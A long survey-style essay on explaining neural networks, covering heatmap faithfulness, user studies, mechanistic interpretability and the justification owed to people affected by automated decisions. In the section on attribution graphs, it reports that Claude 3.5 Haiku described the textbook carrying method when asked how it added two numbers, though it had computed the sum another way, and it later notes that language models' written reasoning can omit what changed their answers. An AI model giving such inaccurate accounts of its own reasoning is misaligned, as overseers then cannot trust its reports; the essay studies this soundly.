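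Elimination is the most interesting of the three because it tests the features that an explanation marks as irrelevant. For the white image in OR, gradients and occlusion both give each of the two pixels a score of 0. Removing either pixel leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, so both explanations fail. Shapley values pass only because they give no pixel a score of 0, which leaves nothing to remove.

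Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this rule. The pixel sets that ReX finds come close to meeting it, since the network gives the same answer when everything else is masked. Elimination is stricter, because the answer must also stay the same under every partial removal.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably also distort factors that make a difference. One remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. But this would require a rule for combining conflicting results, and several explanations may confuse people who aren't engineers.

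Even a method that passes these tests can mislead its users. The gas law succeeds partly because its users know enough physics to recognise its idealizations, but most people who see a heatmap don't have the equivalent knowledge. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, attributes deceptive explanations not only to malice but also to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities.

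### Understanding the network or the world

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model isn't enough for this. We check reliability by comparing a model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the model, but neither check involves examining how the world produces the outcome.

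The classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag is a simple example. A faithful heatmap of it highlights the tag, so we learn about the classifier and the collection of photographs, but not about horses. This would be true even if every horse photograph in the world carried the tag.

Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, as long as theory, evidence from better-understood systems or an experiment supports the suggestion. This limits Fleisher's comparison. Biologists use the model of bats to understand bats, but a LIME model is a model of another model, and understanding that other model is at most a step towards understanding the world.

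### Whether heatmaps help people predict a network

Fleisher holds that people understand an output if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information in that explanation. Páez similarly defines understanding a system in terms of using it successfully. Experimenters can test this by asking people to predict what a network will do.

In 2020 Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues showed 64 people examples of an image classifier's successes and mistakes, then asked them whether it would recognise the object in a new photograph. People who also saw relevance propagation heatmaps for the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not. The heatmaps helped them notice some of the features the network responded to. But random guessing would have been right half the time, so the network remained mostly unpredictable to both groups.

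Julien Colin and colleagues ran a larger test in 2022, with more than a thousand participants and three kinds of task. In one, the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and some heatmaps helped people discover this. Some also helped people learn how a classifier sorted leaves, which is hard to do without training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, none of the heatmap methods helped. Standard faithfulness scores were also poor predictors of which methods helped people.

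The results make sense if heatmaps help mainly when people need to know where in the image the network is looking. If a network relies on snow in the background, a map that highlights the background reveals most of its strategy, but if it relies on the shape of an ear, a highlighted ear reveals much less.

People may also feel that they understand when they don't. In a 2022 study called HIVE, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed nearly a thousand participants visual explanations from four methods, including Grad-CAM. Participants found about 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. When shown explanations for four possible classes, they picked the correct class about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

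### Whether explanations improve decisions

In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, favour pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these predictions highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could have noticed the fault.

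| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but heatmaps of this kind are unlikely to be an adequate safeguard against a biased model. Most of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, and better training might have changed how they read the maps.

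*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two controlled studies in which an AI system assisted people with judgments about text. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive hotel reviews. When people had to decide whether a review was positive or negative, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what they could already work out for themselves.

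This is probably because most people can tell whether a review is favourable but are bad at spotting fake ones. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. A heatmap on an ordinary photograph often highlights the object people had already seen.

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, give little evidence that adding explanations to AI predictions generally improves people's performance. In 2022 Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with AI predictions and explanations than with no help, but no better than with the predictions alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. These averages cover very different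 tasks and methods, so explanations may still help in particular cases.

Overtrust remains a concern in later work. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed in a user study that explanations can mislead people even when they follow the field's best practice. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations may give doctors misplaced confidence, and object to evaluations that treat trust as user satisfaction.

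*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes this dilemma in a study of explanations for fake-review detection. Explanations that were faithful to the model could seem opaque or arbitrary to users. Users found explanations shaped by human reasoning useful and persuasive, but these were less closely connected to what the model had done. The paper argues that evaluations of an explanation should consider what people make of it in practice as well as how well it reflects the model's internal causes.

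This is a good reason to test explanations on people, but asking them whether an explanation is useful is not enough. Participants in HIVE who found explanations of wrong answers convincing would presumably have called those explanations useful too. A better test is whether people can predict the network's next output or catch its mistakes, because their answers can be checked against what the network does.

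## Recovering a causal account at a coarser level

Heatmaps and linear approximations relate a network's inputs to its outputs and leave out the steps in between. Some researchers instead shorten the full causal chain by grouping many of its steps into a few larger ones and keeping the causal relations between the groups. If this works, people can have a causal explanation without the full chain.

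Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out a theory of such summaries in *Causal Abstraction*. They accept that anyone who has a network's weights already has all the low-level causal facts about it, but argue that people still don't understand the principles behind its behaviour. They compare the network to a running computer program, which we can describe either as changes to individual bits in the hardware or as a sequence of instructions. The second description leaves out a great deal but is still precise.

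The search for accounts of this kind inside trained networks is called mechanistic interpretability, and its methods resemble those of biology.

### Mechanisms in organisms and in networks

A biologist who explains how the heart moves blood names its parts, such as chambers and valves, says what each part does, and shows how their arrangement produces the flow. The biologist doesn't need to track individual molecules. Philosophers of science call this kind of account a mechanistic explanation.

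*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how scientists arrive at a causal account. They break the system's behaviour into simpler tasks (decomposition) and look for the parts that carry out each task (localisation). Sometimes they also build a model from those parts to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). Each part has smaller parts, but the explanation stops at whatever level the people asking for it find unproblematic.

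Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that we should study complex networks as we study organisms, because their units acquire their roles in training rather than from a programmer's design. They doubt that applying heatmaps and similar methods case by case will ever explain how a system works. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A heatmap that highlights the label doesn't explain why the label affects the classification more than the fruit does. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

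A strict philosopher of mechanisms may object that a network is a mathematical description with no physical parts. Rabiza grants that the description is incomplete without the hardware and calls it a "mechanism sketch". The missing detail matters for explaining why a model runs too slowly on a phone, but hardly matters for explaining why it misclassified an apple as a phone.

The best-known example of all three strategies comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Between 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a group of its units that respond to curves. They generated the image that most excites each unit in the first five layers, sorted the units into families, and traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors to the pixels. They found a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular task) with about 50,000 parameters. In this circuit,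 simple edge filters combine into line fragments, the fragments combine into lines and early curves, and these combine into curves.

They then considered the rival explanation that the units recognise particular curved objects. Artificial curves with various fills and colours also excited the units, which counts against that explanation. Finally, they set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their own account, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a wrong account would probably have failed it.

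The result still explains only a small part of the classifier. The circuit accounts for less than 1% of InceptionV1's parameters, which number about seven million. It explains why certain units respond to curves, but not why the network labels a given photograph "dog".

### Copying a hidden value from one run to another

An image that excites a unit shows what the unit responds to, but not whether the network uses its value. To find out, researchers intervene, most often by activation patching:

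1. Run the network on one input and save its hidden values.
2. Run it on a second input that gets a different output.
3. Run the second input again, but overwrite one hidden value with the one saved from the first run.
4. Check whether the output changes to match the first input's.

In the AND network, the white image gives the hidden unit a value of 1, and the image (1,0) gives it a value of 0. If we run (1,0) again with the hidden value set to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, although the second pixel is still black.

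Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, do the same with a vision transformer trained to recognise sounds from spectrograms, pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They save the values the network computes for the sound of a vacuum cleaner and copy them into a run on the sound of rain, one module at a time. Copying the first module's values raises the network's score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changes its answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. Copying the values of either of the next two modules also changes the answer.

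Researchers can instead set a hidden value to zero or to its average over many inputs. But the unit may never take the value zero in normal use, which raises the same doubt as the grey square over the dog's face. A copied value is at least one the network produced itself, although its combination with the other values may be new.

Patching shows where a difference between two inputs matters, which is only part of an explanation. The spectrogram experiment doesn't reveal what the first three modules compute, and it covers only one pair of sounds. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If changing some hidden values makes it refuse, we may conclude that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of request.

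Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a warning from research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain region of the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, which suggests that the region is needed for song. But after permanent damage to the same region, the birds recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should state what operation they think a component performs and predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave unchanged.

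### When a small model summarises a large one

Causal abstraction turns that advice into a definition. It relates two structural causal models, a large one that is the network and a small one that is our proposed explanation. An alignment assigns each variable in the small model a group of variables in the large one and maps the group's values to values of that variable. The groups can't overlap, and some of the network's variables may belong to none of them.

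The small model is an abstraction of the large one if, for every intervention that the alignment can translate:

translation of (large model after the intervention) = small model after the translated intervention

Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the small model.

For AND, a natural small model has one variable between the pixels and the output:

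B = yes if both pixels are lit, otherwise no

output = 1 if B is yes, otherwise 0

We align B with the hidden unit, translate 1 as "yes" and 0 as "no", and ignore the inner sum. To test the small model, we copy the hidden unit's value from a run on one image into a run on another, do the same with B in the small model, and compare the outputs. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Here are the results when (1,0) receives the copied value, counting a pixel as lit if its value is at least 0.5.

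| Image that supplies the value | Hidden unit | B | Network's output | Small model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| One white pixel (0, 1) | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Grey (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 1 |

If every pixel is black or white, a supplying image can be paired with a receiving one in 16 ways, and the two models agree on all 16. "The output was 1 because both pixels were lit" is therefore a causal explanation in the full sense, since it gives the right result when we change the hidden unit as well as when we change the pixels.

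The match fails on the grey image. Raising the threshold so that only pure white counts as lit doesn't help, because the small model then predicts 0 while the network still outputs 0.2.

Researchers measure the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions on which the two models agree. According to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means the abstraction is exact, and anything lower means it is approximate. Suppose we draw grey images at random and count an output of 0.5 or more as 1. The models disagree when both pixels are at least 0.5 but the total brightness is below 1.5. This happens for an eighth of all images, so the accuracy is 87.5%.

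We could restore the exact match by replacing B with "the amount by which the total brightness exceeds 1", but that only restates the network's formula in words. The yes-or-no model is simpler but covers fewer images. Unlike with most heatmaps, we know where this model is exact (black and white pixels) and where it is approximate (greys).

The small models also separate OR from AND. On black-and-white images, OR's hidden unit represents "no pixel is lit", and the output is 1 unless that is true. For the white image, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave each pixel a score of 0.5 in both networks, while the small models explain AND's output by "both pixels were lit" and OR's by "at least one pixel was lit".

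In larger networks, a concept is often spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes AND on two pixels. It rotates the pixel values by 20 degrees before storing them in two hidden units, so each unit holds a mixture of both pixels. If we copy the first unit's value from the white image into a run on (1,0), the hidden layer holds what an image with pixels of about 1.32 and 0.12 would have produced, and no such image exists. To change only one pixel, we have to undo the rotation, copy that pixel's value, and rotate back. Distributed alignment search finds suitable rotations by gradient descent.

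### What researchers have found in language models

Recent research of this kind has mainly studied language models. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it whether an amount of money lay between two limits. A small causal model with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit, fitted well. It answers "yes" when the amount satisfies both limits and "no" otherwise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings. But Wu and colleagues had to propose the candidate models themselves, and nobody has a systematic way of choosing which candidates to test.

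Other researchers start from the network's parts. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

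Single units make poor parts for such circuits, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic looked for better parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is an extra network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Its training minimises:

(original values − rebuilt values)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

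The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. The method extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A person who rated features and units without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which connect such features to explain a single output. The researchers trained a stand-in model that replaces many of the original model's units with features. They recorded which features were active for one prompt and calculated how strongly each raised or lowered the activity of the others. They then drew the strongest connections as a graph and tested it by intervening on the original model.

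Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the attribution graph showed an intermediate step through features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". A heatmap of the prompt could not have shown this step, because the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the 1.

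Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs showed only a small part of the computation. In tests on a smaller model, the best version of the stand-in predicted the same next word as the original model for about half of a varied set of prompts. To make a graph match the original model on a particular prompt, the researchers added error terms, which nobody can interpret.

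### Backup pathways

Copying or deleting one value at a time can fail when a network has two ways of reaching the same output. We can build such a network by computing AND twice and combining the results with OR's formula:

h1 = h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

On black-and-white images, this network gives the same outputs as AND. For the white image, both hidden units are 1. Setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tests them one by one would conclude that neither matters. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. If we copy the 1 from just one of these units into the run on (1,0), the output rises to 1, which suggests that this unit alone produces the output.

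Real networks also have backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that supply the name "Mary", other heads that had done little before took over part of the work. Researchers call this kind of compensation the "hydra effect". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a case of overdetermination, like the two rocks that break a window together, and considers it the main difficulty for causal methods. The paper proposes probing the network further with more targeted interventions.

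For the doubled network, that means changing both units at once. The revised definition of actual cause that Chockler and colleagues use correctly counts the two units together as the cause. But a large network has far too many combinations of units to test them all, so researchers need a hypothesis about which units might compensate for each other.

They cannot rely on attribution patching, a popular shortcut, to supply it. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a copied value by multiplying the slope of the output by the change in the value. This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, instead of a separate run for every component. In the doubled network, the slope at the white image is 0 for both units, so the estimated effect of changing both is 0, but the true effect is −1. Saturation causes the same error in gradient heatmaps.

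### Several explanations that fit perfectly

Backups also make it unclear which explanation is right. In the doubled network, the paths through h1 and h2 each compute AND on their own, so both are perfect circuits for the same behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically by training networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations for a given circuit. They also started from two proposed algorithms for XOR and found that each matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions in more than one place.

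Two algorithms for XOR can always give the same output but have different intermediate steps. For example, one can check whether at least one input is true but not both, while another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is.

Philosophers often accept several explanations of one thing when they answer different questions or describe different levels. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the method of simplification fixed, which rules out this defence of multiple explanations. They suggest that we could accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network, or adopt stricter criteria if we think there should be only one.

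Their result weakens claims about *the* algorithm more than claims about a particular intervention. If a network has room for two computations of the same function, accounts of both may be true of different parts of it, just as either white pixel is enough for OR. But a researcher who finds one circuit can't assume that blocking it will block the behaviour.

Hu and colleagues point to studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. On this view, an output can have a stable explanation at the level of the algorithm even if it has no unique explanation at the level of components.

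*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a test for whether two networks share an algorithm that doesn't require identifying the algorithm. The test alters the parts of each network that don't contribute to the behaviour, to produce variants that should still use the same algorithm. If the two networks' hidden values are as similar to each other as they are to those of their own variants, the networks probably work alike. The score, called congruence, is near 1 when this comparison can't tell the networks apart.

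They first tried this on 600 networks that detect whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruence averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task with Mary and John. Congruence averaged 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the result to a Pythia model many times its size.

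For the language models, though, Sun and Toneva decided which parts they could safely alter by relying on circuits that others had already identified, so their test can't replace circuit discovery.

### Abstractions that fit untrained networks

In the worked example, translating from the network to the small model was trivial because 1 meant "yes" and 0 meant "no". For large networks, researchers train a function to do the translating. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it.

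The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's values still identify the input exactly, which seems to be nearly true of large networks. A flexible enough translator can then recover the input from the hidden values, run the proposed algorithm itself, and write back whatever hidden values lead to the required output. The match is perfect, but only because the translator runs the algorithm. A translator can't do this with AND's single hidden unit, which doesn't identify the input because its value is 0 for three of the four black-and-white images.

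The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained translators for a task that asks whether two pairs of items either both match or both don't. With a complicated translator, interchange intervention accuracy was above 80% even for networks with random weights. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, it reached 100% for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

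With a linear translator, which can only rotate the hidden values, random networks no longer fit. Accuracy on the language task was close to perfect only after the model had finished training. These results are a good reason to prefer linear translators, but that preference assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some of them in other ways. Restricting the translator to linear maps therefore lowers the risk of finding a mechanism that isn't there, but it may cause researchers to miss a real one.

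Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect translator exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Their experiments suggest a partial solution, which is to give a match more weight when the translator is simple, because simpler translators were enough as training progressed. Running the same analysis on random copies of the network, as *The Dead Salmons* recommends for claims about learning, would give researchers a baseline for comparison.

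### From complete accounts to useful ones

Even if researchers solved all of these problems, the accounts they have so far would cover only a small part of what any large network does. Kästner and Crook respond to the objection about size by arguing that nobody needs to inspect every parameter, because patterns recur. InceptionV1, for instance, has many curve detectors that differ only in the orientation they respond to. Kästner and Crook add that researchers can automate some of the work and that insights from one model may transfer to others. These are reasons to expect faster progress, but not to expect that the rest of what networks do will be as simple as curve detection.

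Some leading researchers have given up on a complete account for now. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes had done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it gave autoencoder work a lower priority. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues on the same team announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a practical problem, find a measurable proxy task, and use whatever method does best, whether or not it involves the model's internals.

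Others disagree. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has few connections. The circuits for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. Such models take a lot of compute to train and are far weaker than the leading ones, so the method is more a way to build networks people can understand than a way to explain the networks they use. A survey by Barez and colleagues lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current directions in the field.

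The pragmatic turn resembles the earlier turn to heatmaps, since in both cases researchers stopped seeking a complete account and settled for something that helps. But those who adopted heatmaps mostly gave up on examining the inside of the network and continued to call the result an explanation. The pragmatists still read and change hidden values when it helps, and many no longer promise an explanation.

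They also decide how to measure success before they choose a method. For example, they can judge a probe for harmful requests by whether it catches more of them than a rival method. With heatmaps, by contrast, researchers proposed the formulas years before the main tests of whether the maps depended on what the network had learned.

Joshi and colleagues criticize this approach because success on the chosen task doesn't show when a method will continue to work. For example, a probe may pick up on the wording of the harmful requests in its test set and miss the same requests in another language. Predicting that failure requires knowing which properties of the text the probe's signal depends on, and finding that out takes interventions like those used in patching.

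## What is owed to a person affected by a decision

Heatmaps, stand-in models and circuits are all accounts of how an output was produced. Someone harmed by a decision usually also wants to know whether it was justified, and a causal account alone doesn't answer that question.

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a network that computes AND. The first input is 1 if the applicant has repaid earlier debts, the second is 1 if the applicant's income covers the instalments, and the bank lends only if the output is 1. For an applicant with inputs (1, 0), the hidden unit is 0, the output is 0 and the bank refuses. Now suppose the weights stay the same, but the second input records whether the applicant was born in the country. The full causal chain is identical for the same inputs, but the bank had a defensible reason only for the first refusal. To tell the two refusals apart, we need to know what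 the inputs stand for and which standards apply to lending, and neither is in the network.

We need some causal knowledge to judge a decision. For example, we can't tell whether a person's birthplace was the reason for a refusal without knowing whether it made a difference. Writers disagree about how much causal knowledge is necessary.

### Reasons like the ones people give

Zerilli thinks a person affected by a decision often needs only what a good human official would provide, a short statement of what the decision-maker believed and was trying to do. The argument relies on Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we predict its behavior from what its parts are for, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we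 treat it as a rational agent and ask what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. We could predict its next move by following the electrons through its circuits, but that would take an enormous amount of work. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then rank the legal moves and expect it to choose one of the best few.

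Zerilli applies the intentional stance to a network with 80 inputs and hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units that scores prisoners for the risk of reoffending. On this stance, the network's beliefs include the facts about the prisoner and whatever generalisations it acquired in training, such as "a serious offence and an age above 21 mean high risk". Anyone who knows these can predict many of its scores. Zerilli claims only that something in the network plays a role similar to that of beliefs and that describing it this way makes its behaviour easier to predict, not that it literally has beliefs.

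An explanation of this kind has to be brief, and it has to let people predict the system's outputs much better than chance. Zerilli gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. Learning that the council wanted to protect the area's parks is far more useful to residents than brain scans of every member at the moment of voting. Human brains are no easier to follow than deep networks, and we still accept stated reasons from judges, so Zerilli sees no basis for demanding more of a machine in the same job. The reasons can also be enough to overturn a decision. If a risk tool treats Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, the prisoner needs no further detail to challenge the score.

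Zerilli's example of success comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately trained it on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and only 3 did afterwards. Zerilli reads the explanation as a statement of belief, "snow in an image indicates a wolf", which anyone can reject because snow is not a feature of wolves.

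The proposal has the same weakness Rudin found in stand-in models. A stated reason such as race can match every output without being what produced them. Zerilli grants that citing race would be somewhat misleading if the tool never used it, but thinks the explanation would still be valuable because it picks up a real correlation between race and the score. The difference matters a great deal to a defendant, whose lawyer would argue differently against a tool that uses race than against one whose other inputs happen to disadvantage one group.

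An intervention can reveal the difference, because the tool's owner can change only the recorded race and run the tool again. This also weakens the comparison with judges. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives, and we accept those reasons partly because we can't rerun a judge with one fact changed. Since we can rerun a network, it is reasonable to require that the reasons given for its output pass this test.

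Zerilli also says that engineers repairing a malfunction need a deeper account, as does anyone facing a correlation that nobody can interpret. The argument covers classifiers trained on labelled examples, which Zerilli considers too simple to deceive anyone. It doesn't apply to language models, whose written reasoning can omit what changed their answer.

### Models that a person can follow from start to finish

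Rudin would avoid the problem by using models whose stated reasons are the whole computation. She argues that the usual objection, that such models are less accurate, is largely a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of arrests.

The main example is CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts another arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that can use more than a hundred pieces of information.

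In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Zerilli cites this study as evidence that two variables are enough to predict the tool's scores. But the study tested predictions of reoffending, not of COMPAS scores, so it is better evidence for Rudin's claim that the complicated tool was unnecessary.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to do well. When a dataset allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible but unproven, and finding the simple model can be computationally hard.

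A model's decisions aren't justified just because people can read the model. The CORELS list uses sex, so it predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested and that a 19-year-old woman with no record won't be. The advantage of the list is that the man can see this in a few seconds and object to it.

The evidence is much thinner for photographs, where a single column of data is the brightness of one pixel. A 2023 review by Sajid Ali and colleagues, which Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann quote in *Hidden Risks* (2025), concluded that "Transparent models cannot handle sophisticated real-world applications." Rudin's group has tried to show otherwise. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that works by comparison:

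1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of internal values.
2. The network compares each part of the grid with stored prototypes, which come from patches of training images, such as the head of a particular species of bird.
3. It multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

A user can read that the bird got its label because its head looks like this head and its wing looks like that wing. On a standard collection of 200 bird species, these networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks.

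Later work found that the comparisons were less readable than they seemed. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes people hardly notice, including ordinary image compression, could greatly alter which patches the network treated as similar. In 2024 Mikołaj Sacha and colleagues showed that the score for a highlighted patch can depend on pixels outside it. In the HIVE experiments, people's judgments of similarity often differed from the scores of prototype models. These problems all come from the convolutional layers in step 1, which are as hard to follow as those of any other network, and only the final sum is readable.

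Another design gives up some accuracy to get exact locations. BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published in 2019, scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores. The heatmap of these scores is therefore part of the computation and needs no baseline. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for a standard ResNet-50. But a deep network still produces each patch's score, so the user learns where the evidence was but not what it was.

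Rudin's recommendation is therefore strong for bail and credit decisions, where the inputs already mean something to people. An institution that chooses a black box for these decisions ought to show what it gains by doing so. For scans and photographs, nobody yet has a model that is competitively accurate and works in a way a person can follow in full.

### Reliability without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic system is accurate than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors already use treatments without fully understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories of how a treatment works have also turned out to be wrong, so London favours careful tests of a system on a clearly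 defined task.

In 2021 Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related argument about knowledge. On their view, called computational reliabilism, we are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes checks that the program does what its designers intended, tests of its results against the world, its past record and expert judgment. None of this requires following the system's steps. They add that justified belief in a result doesn't by itself justify acting on it, since a doctor must also consider what the patient wants and what the treatment would cost them.

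The best-known difficulty for this view comes from research on pneumonia patients. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, scoring 0.86 (guessing scores 0.5), compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

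The rule was true of the records, probably because, as Zerilli explains, patients with asthma got more aggressive treatment, which improved their chances. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same rule and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

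Rich Caruana and colleagues told this story in 2015, when they introduced a readable alternative that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.858 on the pneumonia records from the earlier study, slightly better than the opaque models they compared it with. Doctors can look at the asthma term and remove it.

London's defenders can reply that the network had been shown only to predict outcomes under existing care, which is not what the hospitals wanted it for, and that a trial in actual use would have tested the right thing. This is correct, but a trial would have exposed patients to the mistake, whereas the readable rule revealed it before anyone was hurt. The trial's average result might also have looked good despite the mistake, since most pneumonia patients don't have asthma.

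Reliability is also measured across a group. If a credit score is right for 95% of applicants, the bank has a good reason to use it, but that figure does not help an applicant who believes they are among the other 5% to show it. London's analogy with drugs is weaker here because a patient who takes aspirin can usually tell whether the headache has gone, whereas someone refused a loan never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid it.

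### Making sense of what happened

Rebera and colleagues argue that technical accounts leave out a further need, which is to make sense of what happened. They define hermeneutic (interpretive) harm as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. This harm is secondary, just as the trauma of a mugging is a harm additional to the mugging itself. It can occur even when a system is unbiased and works exactly as its designers intended.

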